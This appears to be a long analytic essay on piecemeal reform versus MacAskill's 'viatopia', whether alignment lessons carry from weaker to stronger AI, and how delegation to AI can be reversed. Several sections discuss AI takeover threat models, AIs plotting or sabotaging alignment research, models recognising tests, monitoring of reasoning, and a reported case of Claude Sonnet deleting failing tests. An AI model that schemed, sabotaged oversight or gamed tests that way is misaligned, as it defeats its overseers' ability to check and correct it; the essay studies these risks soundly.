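Suppose a factory is the only seller of cement in its region. It can sell *Q* tonnes a day at a price of £(100 − *Q*) a tonne. Each tonne costs £20 to make and causes £50 of harm through pollution, which the factory doesn't pay for. The net benefit to society, which is the cement's value to its buyers minus the production costs and the harm, is 30*Q* − *Q*²/2 pounds a day. The monopoly and the unpaid harm are both distortions, and the government has a standard remedy for each.

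| What the government does | Tonnes sold a day | Net benefit a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | £400 |
| Breaks up the monopoly | 80 | −£800 |
| Taxes pollution at £50 a tonne | 15 | £337.50 |
| Both | 30 | £450 |

The monopolist keeps the price high by selling less than competing firms would, which also limits the pollution. Two standard textbook remedies each make things worse when used alone. Breaking up the monopoly doubles the output and the harm, while a tax makes the monopolist cut back even further, until people go without cement that would have been worth its full cost.

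In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, MacAskill describes a possible case of this in AI policy. He thinks a pause on training new models could do harm if nothing else changed. Developers who had fallen behind, some of them less scrupulous than the leaders, would catch up, and everyone could go on stockpiling chips. If somebody then broke the pause, AI could advance even faster than before. He sees more promise in slowing the growth of computing power, though he has some of the same worries about that. A training pause and a limit on chips might therefore be like the two remedies for the cement factory, which work only in combination. Whether they are depends on facts about enforcement that can't be derived from the theory.

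The theory undermines the assumption that a series of sensible repairs must add up to an improvement, so reformers have to check whether theirs do. But it doesn't favour large packages as such. A package that fixes five distortions and leaves a sixth in place can also do harm, and working out which packages are safe requires the sort of knowledge that Popper thought planners lack.

### Would anyone act differently?

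A commenter called Simon asked MacAskill for cases in which protopianism and viatopianism would recommend different actions, since someone solving urgent problems would also want abundance, knowledge and safety. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill answered that AI may soon be able to prevent many of the deaths that happen each year, so a protopian might want to reach that point as quickly as possible. Someone aiming for viatopia would accept slower cures if hurrying made the world more likely to get stuck with a terrible future. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an AI that might kill everyone in the near term is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that this risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism at least gives no reason to rank it above other urgent problems.

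MacAskill's description is a little unfair to Popper, and fits Kelly's protopia or Lindblom's officials better. Popper told reformers to fight the greatest evils as well as the most urgent ones, and most people would count extinction among the greatest. He also did not object to a series of reforms that share a direction.

Popper would even agree with one of MacAskill's more controversial recommendations, that power should be widely distributed. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer that very few actors, perhaps only one, control powerful AI until the danger has passed. MacAskill thinks a single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and, with no equals to argue with, would be less likely to improve them. Popper said much the same about planners who silence complaints.

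MacAskill and Popper differ over what would be left to do once the obvious evils were gone. MacAskill thinks a world without poverty, disease or dictatorship could still fall far short of the best one, because the best future may be a narrow target. In the interview he says that if removing the obvious evils were enough, viatopia wouldn't be very interesting, since people would probably get there anyway. Popper's engineer leaves ultimate ends to the citizens and has no way to measure how far they are from a near-best future. So the case that viatopia is more than careful piecemeal reform depends a good deal on MacAskill's disputed claim about value.

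### Judging a waystation

David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, aiming for viatopia instead achieves nothing. MacAskill did not answer him in the discussion, but the essay's examples suggest a reply. Lost hikers know that high ground will help them reach almost any destination, and a society can know that peace or scientific knowledge will help it reach almost any goal.

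That works better for the list of primary goods than for the definition. To judge whether a society has passed the 50 per cent threshold, someone would have to estimate how good the best feasible future is and how likely the society is to come near it. Viatopia was supposed to let people postpone these questions about the destination. Even the goods on the list can conflict. More technological capability may bring more catastrophic risk, and people who disagree about the destination will probably disagree about how much risk to accept.

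Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, doubts that people can agree even on how to reflect. They disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks most of them lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to examine their values well. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. People also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and they are reluctant to admit this because doing so would lower their status. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

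MacAskill concedes much of this in the interview. He isn't confident that people's moral views would converge, no matter how long they reflected, and he thinks many people who accepted a moral argument would still not act on it. He puts more hope in compromise. Suppose one group wants to create as many happy lives as possible and another cares mainly about the Earth and the near future. The first could settle distant star systems while the second looked after the Earth, and each might get nearly everything it wanted. Compromise would be much harder between two groups that both want to fill the universe, but with different kinds of happiness. MacAskill's biggest worry is blackmail, since a group could threaten to create things that others find abhorrent unless they met its demands.

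Simon suggested that ordinary markets, with more than one superintelligence and taxes on harm, might serve as a viatopia because they let a good future emerge without anyone having to define it. Ord replied that economic theory supports weaker conclusions about markets than people often think. Under ideal conditions, markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that could still be true if one person had everything and eight billion lived in misery. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan.

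Compromises and markets both need agreed rules. Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, where people who can't yet agree on the laws may still agree on how to make them. MacAskill liked the comparison and praised the American convention of 1787 for fixing a method that left later generations free to change a great deal. But that constitution also protected slavery, which Americans abolished only after a civil war, so a procedure that permits correction doesn't guarantee that people will use it on the worst mistakes.

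### A rival or a version?

Most of what MacAskill recommends is compatible with piecemeal engineering, and some of it would make that approach work better. Keeping many futures open lets people undo a step, and spreading power widely means someone is left to object when a step goes wrong. *Better Futures* also has a section on explicitly temporary commitments. If a treaty on AI expires after ten years, for example, its members have to look at the results before they renew it.

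One commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, proposed a viatopia that follows Popper's approach almost entirely. Different groups would set up different societies, and people who were nearly indifferent between two of them could accept a payment to let a coin toss decide where they lived. Researchers could then compare how the two groups fared. Dukakis would forbid societies to create catastrophic risks for the others. This rule is sensible, but it also means that no society could build a superintelligence as an experiment.

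Charbel Raphael would combine the two approaches by setting aside a "protopia budget" for the most pressing problems and treating viatopia as a shared goal. This division of labour seems about right. Reformers can start with the most urgent problems, and the intermediate goal gives them a reason to reject a solution that would leave them unable to correct the next mistake.

Viatopia conflicts with Popper's method when pursuing it means accepting a definite loss now for a better chance at a near-best future. Nobody can compare the result with the prediction, because the result may not be known for centuries. A government that delayed a cure for this reason could always say that society was on track. People can check more modest claims, such as that voters can still remove a government, or that a hospital could still manage if it switched off its AI. An intermediate goal made up of claims like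 these is a version of piecemeal engineering, with a clearer rule for choosing between steps than Popper gave.

MacAskill's wish for stability is harder to reconcile with small, reversible steps. He wants viatopian arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, but that would also make their designers' mistakes hard to correct. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested viatopia "all the way down", a society that never settles on a final answer and always stays able to improve. Popper would have preferred that to a waystation that people eventually leave for good. Such a society would still need some protection against anyone who wanted to settle on a final answer, and later generations could find the choice of protection very hard to reverse.

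## Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI

Any step-by-step path to superintelligence depends on people learning things from each AI that remain true of the next. In a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus listed what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled. A slow approach only postpones the first critical try unless the lessons carry over, in which case that try will be much like the steps before it.

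Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI depends partly on how far apart successive AIs are in ability, and partly on whether an AI's behaviour at one level predicts behaviour at the next. Small steps don't guarantee good predictions, though people often conflate the two. Behaviour can change abruptly after a small step, just as water cooled one degree at a time still freezes at zero. It can also stay the same after a large gain in ability, as when a chess program improves enormously without treating its users any differently.

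### How big the steps are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. An Epoch update of September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since. A researcher who worked on the index points out that the calculation uses only benchmark results, not release dates, so the steadiness doesn't come from an assumption about time.

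METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task an AI can do. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* reflects how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the AI has a 50 per cent chance of success. For example, if *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the AI has a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

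The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and an AI usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The even chance of success is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the people it times are new to them, as a freelancer would be.

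METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that release, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its figures in March 2026, so the exact rate shouldn't carry much weight.

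The measurements are now least reliable for the most capable models, where they matter most. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails, and it is presumably running out of such tasks for the best models. If horizons had started to grow much faster after that, this test might not have shown it.

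The score on a single test can also change far more abruptly than the overall index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard software harness that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. So part of what an AI can do depends on the software around it, which people can change overnight without further training.

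An AI can improve steadily and still start succeeding at a task suddenly. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will finish the task about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. Many dangerous tasks probably have a similar structure, though this example isn't meant as a model of ARC-AGI-3 in particular. Breaking into a well-defended network and staying hidden takes many steps, so an AI could go from hopeless to competent at it while its general ability improved only gradually.

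Whether the gaps between models are growing depends on the units used to measure them. An alignment researcher at Anthropic argued that progress is smooth but exponential, so each model is further ahead of its predecessor than the last one was. The researcher who had worked on Epoch's index replied that one could take the logarithm of the same numbers and call the gaps constant. Both can be right, as in computer chess. A commenter noted that chess hardware became 100 to 1,000 times more powerful each decade, while the programs gained about 400 Elo points, a lead that means winning about ten games for every one lost.

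People who want to use one AI to check the next need to know how many of the newer AI's mistakes the older one would miss. Neither hours nor index points measure this directly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes a little closer by testing how well models do without writing out their reasoning. On 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes when tested this way, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. So a model seems to need written reasoning for most long tasks, and a supervisor can read that reasoning. This is useful as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, but Pachocki reports that it is becoming less dependable.

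None of these trends has to continue. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. He gives perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger explosion. At Epoch's recent rate, even his best guess would mean a rise of at least 42 points in a year, about the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI so far. That is mildly reassuring about the present, but it is little evidence of what would happen after full automation.

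### MacAskill and his critics

MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* soon after it appeared in 2025. He thought it skipped the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. In his view, people will first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align one at human level, then work with both to align something slightly better. He thinks that by the time people have to align a superintelligence, they will have AI help and will know much more about what the first superintelligences will be like.

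Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish says this view was understandable but "has turned out to be quite wrong". If AIs spend years in that range, people might be able to use them for alignment research. Mowshowitz agrees that this is a major source of hope, though he expects the period to last years rather than decades.

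Bensinger replied to MacAskill that a gradual takeoff would not remove the first critical try. He doubted that AI's abilities would grow smoothly, and added that even if they did, their practical effects might not. He thought a slower takeoff was better only as driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

He also pointed out that advocates of a gradual takeoff are less sure of it than their plans require. Christiano, who did more than most to popularise the idea, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he did. The steady trend since then is some evidence for Christiano's original view, but it covers only AIs that people still largely build.

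Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Bensinger read MacAskill as wanting developers to race to superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he wants society to be able to slow AI down and does not object to governments monitoring computing power. He puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 per cent. He recommends doing many things that each help a little, and fears that people will give up if they hear that only a global ban can save them.

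Their remaining disagreement is quite narrow. Bensinger, like Yudkowsky, thinks research on today's AI is useful but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it won't be enough, given that AIs of about human ability would do some of the research and that controlling them might give people more time. A commenter asked in reply how anyone could be sure that it would be enough.

Both questions are fair, but they bear on different conclusions. Showing that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone requires ruling out nearly every way research might succeed, but a much smaller chance of failure is enough to show that people shouldn't build it yet. Bensinger himself remarked that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Clara Collier, another reviewer, made a similar point in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a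 reply to her review. She found the book's case perhaps plausible without a radical jump in ability, but could not see how it could be certain.

### When trouble would start

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes the level of ability at which AIs begin to want to overthrow people from the level at which they could do it.

If AIs begin plotting against people long before they could win, researchers can catch them, try remedies and see which ones work. If they begin long after they could win, people will for a while have AIs that are better than humans at nearly everything and aren't plotting, and these can help with alignment. It would be really bad if AIs began plotting at about the level of capability at which they could win. Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect this, since individual people can plot against others but can't overpower humanity.

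Yudkowsky replied by retelling his argument about the first critical try as a story about people raising dragons. To illustrate it with numbers, he supposed that two dozen things change between the AIs that people can safely study and the ones that could kill them. People notice early signs of twelve of these changes and anticipate six more. The other six, which nobody foresaw, cause a third of the safety measures to fail, and in his story everyone then dies.

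Another participant objected that losing a third of the safety measures is fatal only if people need all of them. Suppose there are three measures, each with an independent one in three chance of failing. If all three have to work, people survive about 30 per cent of the time. If any one is enough, they survive about 96 per cent of the time. But if the same unforeseen change would defeat all three, they survive about 67 per cent of the time, whether they need all three measures or only one. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether safety measures would fail independently. An intelligent AI that was plotting against people would look for a weakness the measures share, which makes the 96 per cent figure hard to believe in that case.

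Shlegeris doubted that so many changes would come at once, because machine learning does not usually work like that. Yudkowsky answered with examples such as AIs becoming smarter than any person and then smarter than humanity, writing their own successors, and gaining options they never had in training. He asked whether people really expected these changes to come one at a time, with each problem fixed before the next appeared. The measurements of pace suggest that these changes might be fairly well spread out for now. A feedback loop in AI research would bring them closer together.

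The two also disagreed about existing evidence. Yudkowsky pointed to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. He noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would delete tests that its code had failed rather than fix the code. He thought this showed that the techniques were already failing and that no one had stopped to repair them. Shlegeris considered reward hacking a poor example of a surprise, since many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it for years. If developers learn to reduce a predicted failure after it appears in weak models, piecemeal engineering is working roughly as it should, though this is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has foreseen.

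### Crossing the gap in small hops

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the fullest account of how each AI might align the next. It begins with an optimistic version in which developers train AIs of about human ability to follow instructions, and the AIs keep following them even when they have far more power than they had in training. Developers could then run 10,000 of these AIs at ten times human speed to work on aligning a smarter AI.

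In one month, those AIs would do about 8,300 years of research in total, but each would have only ten months to think. The total matters if alignment mostly needs many separate experiments, but ten months may be far too short if it needs a long series of ideas that each build on the last. The essay acknowledges this and suggests that the AIs might arrange a pause of about a year, far shorter than the halt MIRI wants.

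The essay's other version requires less of the first AI, which would only have to follow instructions on the sort of work it was trained for, such as a machine-learning project that would take an expert 12 months. It wouldn't need to be safe with unlimited power, which even most kind and honest people couldn't safely hold. Its developers would ask it to build a successor that follows instructions on 24-month projects, and that successor would build one for still harder work.

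An AI that can do only 12-month projects might supervise one that can do 24-month projects in two ways. Many copies of the weaker AI could each check part of the stronger AI's work. Or the weaker AI could set questions to which it already knows the answers. For example, it could ask the stronger AI to forecast past events, with the recorded outcomes hidden, and then grade predictions that it could not have made itself.

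The essay claims that no AI in this series ever has to align one much smarter than itself. Yudkowsky's leap from Before to After would become many small steps, with more AI labour available to check each one. The trusted AI could try to seize power along the way, but it would have to disobey an instruction much like those it had followed before. Its circumstances would have changed less than if it had suddenly been put in charge of an army.

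A critic in the comments said that this assumes what it needs to prove, because the first AI in the series must already be aligned. The critic recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to make arguments about whether an alignment plan will work that only look sound to researchers. Researchers can test a program by running it, but they have no such test for a claim about what a much smarter AI will do later.

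The reply was that other AIs, not people, would grade the later work. If superintelligences were building vast structures around the sun, a slightly weaker superintelligence would oversee them, and one slightly weaker than the overseer would have trained it, and so on back to an AI that people could check themselves. This works only if mistakes don't get worse from each AI to the next.

The outcome depends heavily on whether each new AI makes fewer errors than the one before. Suppose the first AI departs from its instructions on 1 per cent of important tasks, and each new AI has 0.8 times the error rate of its predecessor. The tenth new AI then has an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. If the multiplier is 1.5 instead, the rate is about 58 per cent. The essay uses the term "basin of instruction following" for the hoped-for case, in which a partly aligned AI makes a better-aligned one and errors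 shrink. None of the participants offered a measurement of whether errors shrink or grow, and the answer could change as the AIs become more capable.

The alignment researcher at Anthropic considers this general approach the main hope, but worried that a misaligned AI could sabotage alignment research even if it was far too weak to take over. It could make its successor loyal to itself and leave the takeover to that successor. If so, the first mistake that nobody can correct might come when people stop checking the alignment work themselves, well before any AI could overpower humanity. The researcher said that Anthropic had not yet reached this point because it still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems.

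Others expected sabotage to require a lot of reasoning, and thought monitors would notice it in the text a model writes as it thinks. The researcher doubted this, since a model may need very little reasoning to mislead people about an experiment. The hops could still work if several independent AIs and people checked each result, though AIs with the same training might have the same faults.

### Smart enough to help, smart enough to rebel

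Rogero's claim that no AI will be both able to solve alignment and unable to rebel concerns the first few of these steps. He imagines AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety and philosophy, and thinks they might be able to take over the world. He is more than 90 per cent confident that AIs able to solve alignment would probably wonder why they should do it for people.

Rogero doesn't expect AIs to stay ignorant of their own goals. Instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI that asked a person about every one of them would never finish anything. A useful AI therefore has to be good at reconciling competing aims, and Rogero thinks it would become just as good at working out its own. People would also ask it to spend years of subjective time studying what AIs really want. Even if some level of ability were high enough for the research and low enough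 to be safe, he says, developers in a race wouldn't stop there.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, replied that he wasn't counting on AIs failing to notice that they were misaligned. He thinks people could get useful work out of some misaligned AIs by controlling them, although not enough to hand over all safety research. He mainly hopes that AIs just capable enough to take over this research will be aligned, and he asked why Rogero assumed they would have bad goals.

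Rogero said that if people knew how to build a powerful AI without bad goals, they wouldn't need its help to solve alignment. This argument works only if aligning a moderately capable AI is as hard as aligning a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks it is much easier, because the AI would have to pursue its developers' aims honestly, even on work that nobody could easily check, and keep doing so after thinking about its situation, but it wouldn't have to share human values in full. Rogero suspects that even this would require an understanding of minds so deep that most of it would apply to superintelligence anyway.

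A participant in the debate about dragons estimated the odds of the kind of outcome Greenblatt hopes for. The participant gave a 60 per cent chance that AIs would not generally scheme until somewhat after they had overtaken top experts at almost everything, and about a 35 per cent chance that this would hold and alignment work would also be handed over successfully. These estimates are much more hopeful than those of MIRI, which expects near-certain failure, but they still leave a large risk.

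An AI can also fail to help without rebelling. One of Rogero's readers pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Agent-3 really does try to align its successor. It fails for much the same reasons as the people who employ it. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and the decision-makers won't give up performance for safety. Another reader compared alignment to a dig where nobody knows what lies below. A huge amount of ordinary labour will clear the site if it is sand all the way down, but if there is bedrock, the same labour will make impressive progress for a while and then stop.

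### What automated alignment research has achieved

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AIs that work on making other AIs behave as they should, had mitigated ten target failures. This is good evidence that AI can already do some alignment work, and it counts against the idea that any AI able to make progress on alignment would refuse or cause trouble.

But the failures were known in advance, so someone could check whether a remedy had worked, and they were survivable, so a bad remedy did little harm. In a test like this, AI can learn from its mistakes about as easily as Popper's grocer. The hardest part of aligning a superintelligence would be finding failures that nobody has thought of and that people may not live to study. A mitigation also doesn't show that anyone understands the cause. Bensinger complains that researchers patch misbehaviour until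 most of the warning signs disappear, and AI might only make them faster at patching.

Some models can also recognise when people are testing them, which weakens any conclusion drawn from their good behaviour in tests. This problem applies to both the AIs that do the alignment research and the AIs that research is supposed to have improved.

### What would change people's minds

Shlegeris says he would be more pessimistic, and would expect more unpleasant surprises, if strange new behaviour appeared with every tenfold increase in models' effective computing power and researchers couldn't then find it in weaker models. He thinks that so far they could have discovered most such oddities in much weaker models. Yudkowsky is unimpressed, arguing that people die from what they failed to notice, whether or not they could have noticed it.

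Researchers could test both views by writing down, before each new model, which safety measures they expect to keep working and which new problems they expect to find, then counting how often they were wrong. If measures that worked on one generation nearly always worked on the next, and surprises became rarer, the case for small hops would be much stronger. If a third of the measures broke each time, as in Yudkowsky's story, the people who rely on hops should stop. They should also stop if an AI did honest research wherever they could check it and sabotaged the rest.

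Bensinger asks those who expect AI to help with alignment to say what result would convince them it wasn't working, and how much time governments would then have to react. This is a reasonable demand, because without such a threshold people can always hope for a breakthrough from next year's model. The threshold is useful only if they choose it before they see the result and if it can be reached while it is still possible to stop.

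MIRI's side is harder to persuade, because any success with a weaker AI is by definition a success Before. People can't test Yudkowsky's claim about the last step by taking that step. But his reasons for the claim imply that earlier steps should also bring unwelcome surprises, which people can test. A long run of models with no such surprises should lower his confidence. Bensinger suggests another kind of evidence when he complains that researchers have yet to fix even one root cause of misbehaviour in a way they understand. If they could explain why a remedy works and correctly predict when it would fail, they would no longer be relying only on the hope that the next AI resembles the last.

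## Whether work and decisions handed to AI can be taken back

Learning that an AI is faulty is useful only if people can still act on that knowledge. A hospital that stopped training radiologists five years ago may have to keep using a scan-reading AI that it knows misses tumours.

### Delegating with a way back

Popper's advice suggests a fairly definite procedure for handing work to AI. People would start with narrow tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. They would keep enough staff who can still do the work and have the authority to overrule the AI. They would expand the AI's role only when the evidence supported it, and they would keep a practical way to return to the previous arrangement.

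A hospital might begin by having an AI mark suspicious areas on scans that a radiologist reads anyway. If the AI compared well with the radiologists over a year, the hospital could let it clear the obviously healthy scans alone, and later most of the others. Radiologists would still read a random tenth of all scans without help, which would keep them in practice and show how often the AI was wrong. Before each expansion of the AI's role, the hospital would write down the error rate at which it would scale that role back. Once a year it would work without the AI for a week to find out whether it still could.

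Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar approach for new AI products. A regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a controlled trial. The regulator then uses the trial results to decide whether to approve its public release or withdraw it. They find that this works better than taxing AI for its expected harm, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

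The most ambitious proposal is to hand AI safety research itself to AI, which Greenblatt hopes will be possible once AIs are just capable enough to take it over. The procedure would work less well here. A radiologist can check one scan in ten because each scan is a separate case, and a biopsy or a later scan usually shows who was right. Research results build on one another, so an error in unchecked work can undermine the results that somebody did check. People would also hand over the research partly because AI had begun to do it faster than they could follow.

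### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. They showed that preserving it for now has extra value if development is irreversible and people may learn more by waiting, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

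For example, a health service might think there is a 70 per cent chance that an AI reads scans well, which would save £10 million a year, and a 30 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cost £15 million a year. On average, the AI would save £2.5 million a year. Over two years, adopting it permanently now would save an average of £5 million, while waiting until next year would save £2.5 million, so adopting it now seems better.

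But suppose a year's wait would reveal whether the AI is faulty. The service would then adopt it only if it was sound, which is worth 70 per cent of £10 million, or £7 million. The information adds £4.5 million to the value of waiting, more than the £2.5 million the service gives up in the first year. If the service could drop a faulty AI after a year at no cost, however, it should adopt at once, because it would gain on average £2.5 million in the first year and £7 million in the second.

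Waiting can also do permanent harm, as when patients die because a sound AI was late. The OECD points out that spending can be irreversible too, as when fishermen buy boats that they can't use for anything else. Similarly, a government that sets up a large inspectorate for harmless AI won't recover the money. A reversible pilot is attractive because it avoids some of the loss on both sides.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) applied this reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. In their example, secondary schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear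 that students were learning less.

Put simply, a sector should switch when its yearly gain is larger than *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*. Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, *η* is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and *L* is the loss from being stuck. Let the gain be 1, *μ* 20 per cent, *λ* 10 per cent and *L* 200. A sector with a 50 per cent chance of being stuck faces an expected loss of 2 a year and should wait, while a sector with a 20 per cent chance faces a loss of 0.8 and should switch now. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. After a little over eight of them *μ* has fallen to 10 per cent, and the sector that waited can switch too. (The gain and the loss stay fixed in this example, whereas in the full model they grow.)

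Acemoglu and Lensman found that the best path is gradual, with adoption typically speeding up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster usually calls for slower adoption. Its harmful uses become more damaging as it improves, and so much of its benefit lies in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Private firms would still adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those aren't feasible, banning the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk has fallen.

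### Harms that only use reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors have adopted the technology. They say they chose this mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use the technology, and that they come to light sooner when more people use it. Waiting then teaches nobody anything. The health service's choices look quite different under the two assumptions:

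| What the health service does | Value if evidence comes with time | Value if evidence comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts now, with no way back | £5 million | £5 million |
| Waits a year, then decides | £7 million | £2.5 million |
| Adopts now and can drop the AI later | £9.5 million | £9.5 million |

Gans finds that a planner who can reverse adoption may be right to adopt a technology that looks bad at the outset. With a 50 per cent chance of a fault, the health service would expect to lose £2.5 million in the first year. But it would also learn whether the AI was faulty, which would make the second year worth £5 million on average.

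When adoption can't be reversed, it is often best to adopt only in part. Suppose hospitals that adopt the AI can never give it up, and the chance of noticing a fault equals the share of hospitals using it. With the original 30 per cent chance of a fault, the service should start with about 78 per cent of its hospitals, which is worth £5.2 million. If the fault would cost £20 million a year rather than £15 million, the best share falls to about 58 per cent. These first steps are large because the AI is probably sound and the service can afford the loss if it isn't.

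*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (2025) also covers the case where nobody can reverse adoption and the evidence gets clearer as the number of users grows. Early users then take risks that produce lessons only later users can apply. This might be acceptable for a hospital that volunteers for a trial and is paid, but it is harder to justify when the first users expose everyone else to the danger.

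Gans was writing mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for speed depends on people surviving the harms they learn from, so it doesn't apply to an AI that could kill everyone. Neither model covers an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to do as it likes, because the evidence gathered over time or through limited use would then be misleadingly reassuring.

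The politics of gradual change also matter. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled governments in Eastern Europe that had to choose between introducing economic reforms all at once, in a "big bang", or in sequence, when nobody knew how the reforms would turn out. The paper showed that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that the best sequence creates groups who will support the next reform. Gradual reform may also bring in more investment, since investors gain less by waiting to see what happens.

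This helps someone who wants to begin delegating to AI more than someone who may need to stop. The people who benefit from each step will support the next one and oppose going back. If a hospital uses AI to cut spending on radiologists and puts the savings into a new children's ward, parents will defend the AI to keep the ward, even if they have no opinion about how scans are read. A reversible plan therefore also needs people with a reason to support going back, such as radiologists whose jobs include reading scans without AI.

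### What makes a pilot worthwhile

The value of a pilot depends on whether people notice a fault and can then undo the delegation. Suppose fully delegating a task yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. The average is 90 − 100 = −10, so people would do better to keep the task themselves, which yields 0.

A pilot costs 5 in delay if all is well, so it then yields 95. If the AI is faulty, people catch the fault with probability *d*, and once they have caught it, reversal works with probability *r*. A fault that they catch and reverse costs 100, and any other costs 1,000. The average result is

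0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × [100*dr* + 1,000(1 − *dr*)] = −14.5 + 90*dr*.

If people always catch the fault and can always reverse the step, the pilot is worth 75.5. If the chance of catching the fault (*d*) is 0.5 and the chance of being able to reverse the step (*r*) is 0.3, the pilot is worth −1, which is better than delegating everything at once but worse than not delegating. The pilot is better than not delegating only if *dr* is above about 0.16.

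Because the formula multiplies *d* by *r*, raising one helps little while the other stays low. With *r* at 0.1, even perfect detection leaves the average at −5.5. Developers and governments work hard on testing and monitoring AI, which raises *d*. Retaining staff, maintaining skills and keeping older systems working all raise *r*, but they look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

A longer pilot can also make matters worse. Suppose people review the delegation only once, after *n* years. They have an even chance of noticing a fault each year, so *d* = 1 − 0.5^*n*, but their old skills fade, so *r* = 0.7^*n*. The pilot is then worth 17.0 on average if the review comes after one year, 18.6 after two, 5.8 after four and −4.1 after six. By the sixth year people would almost certainly know about the fault, but they could seldom do anything about it.

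These numbers are invented. Using the formula for a real decision would require estimates of *r* from cases where people tried to take work back.

### Endoscopists without their AI

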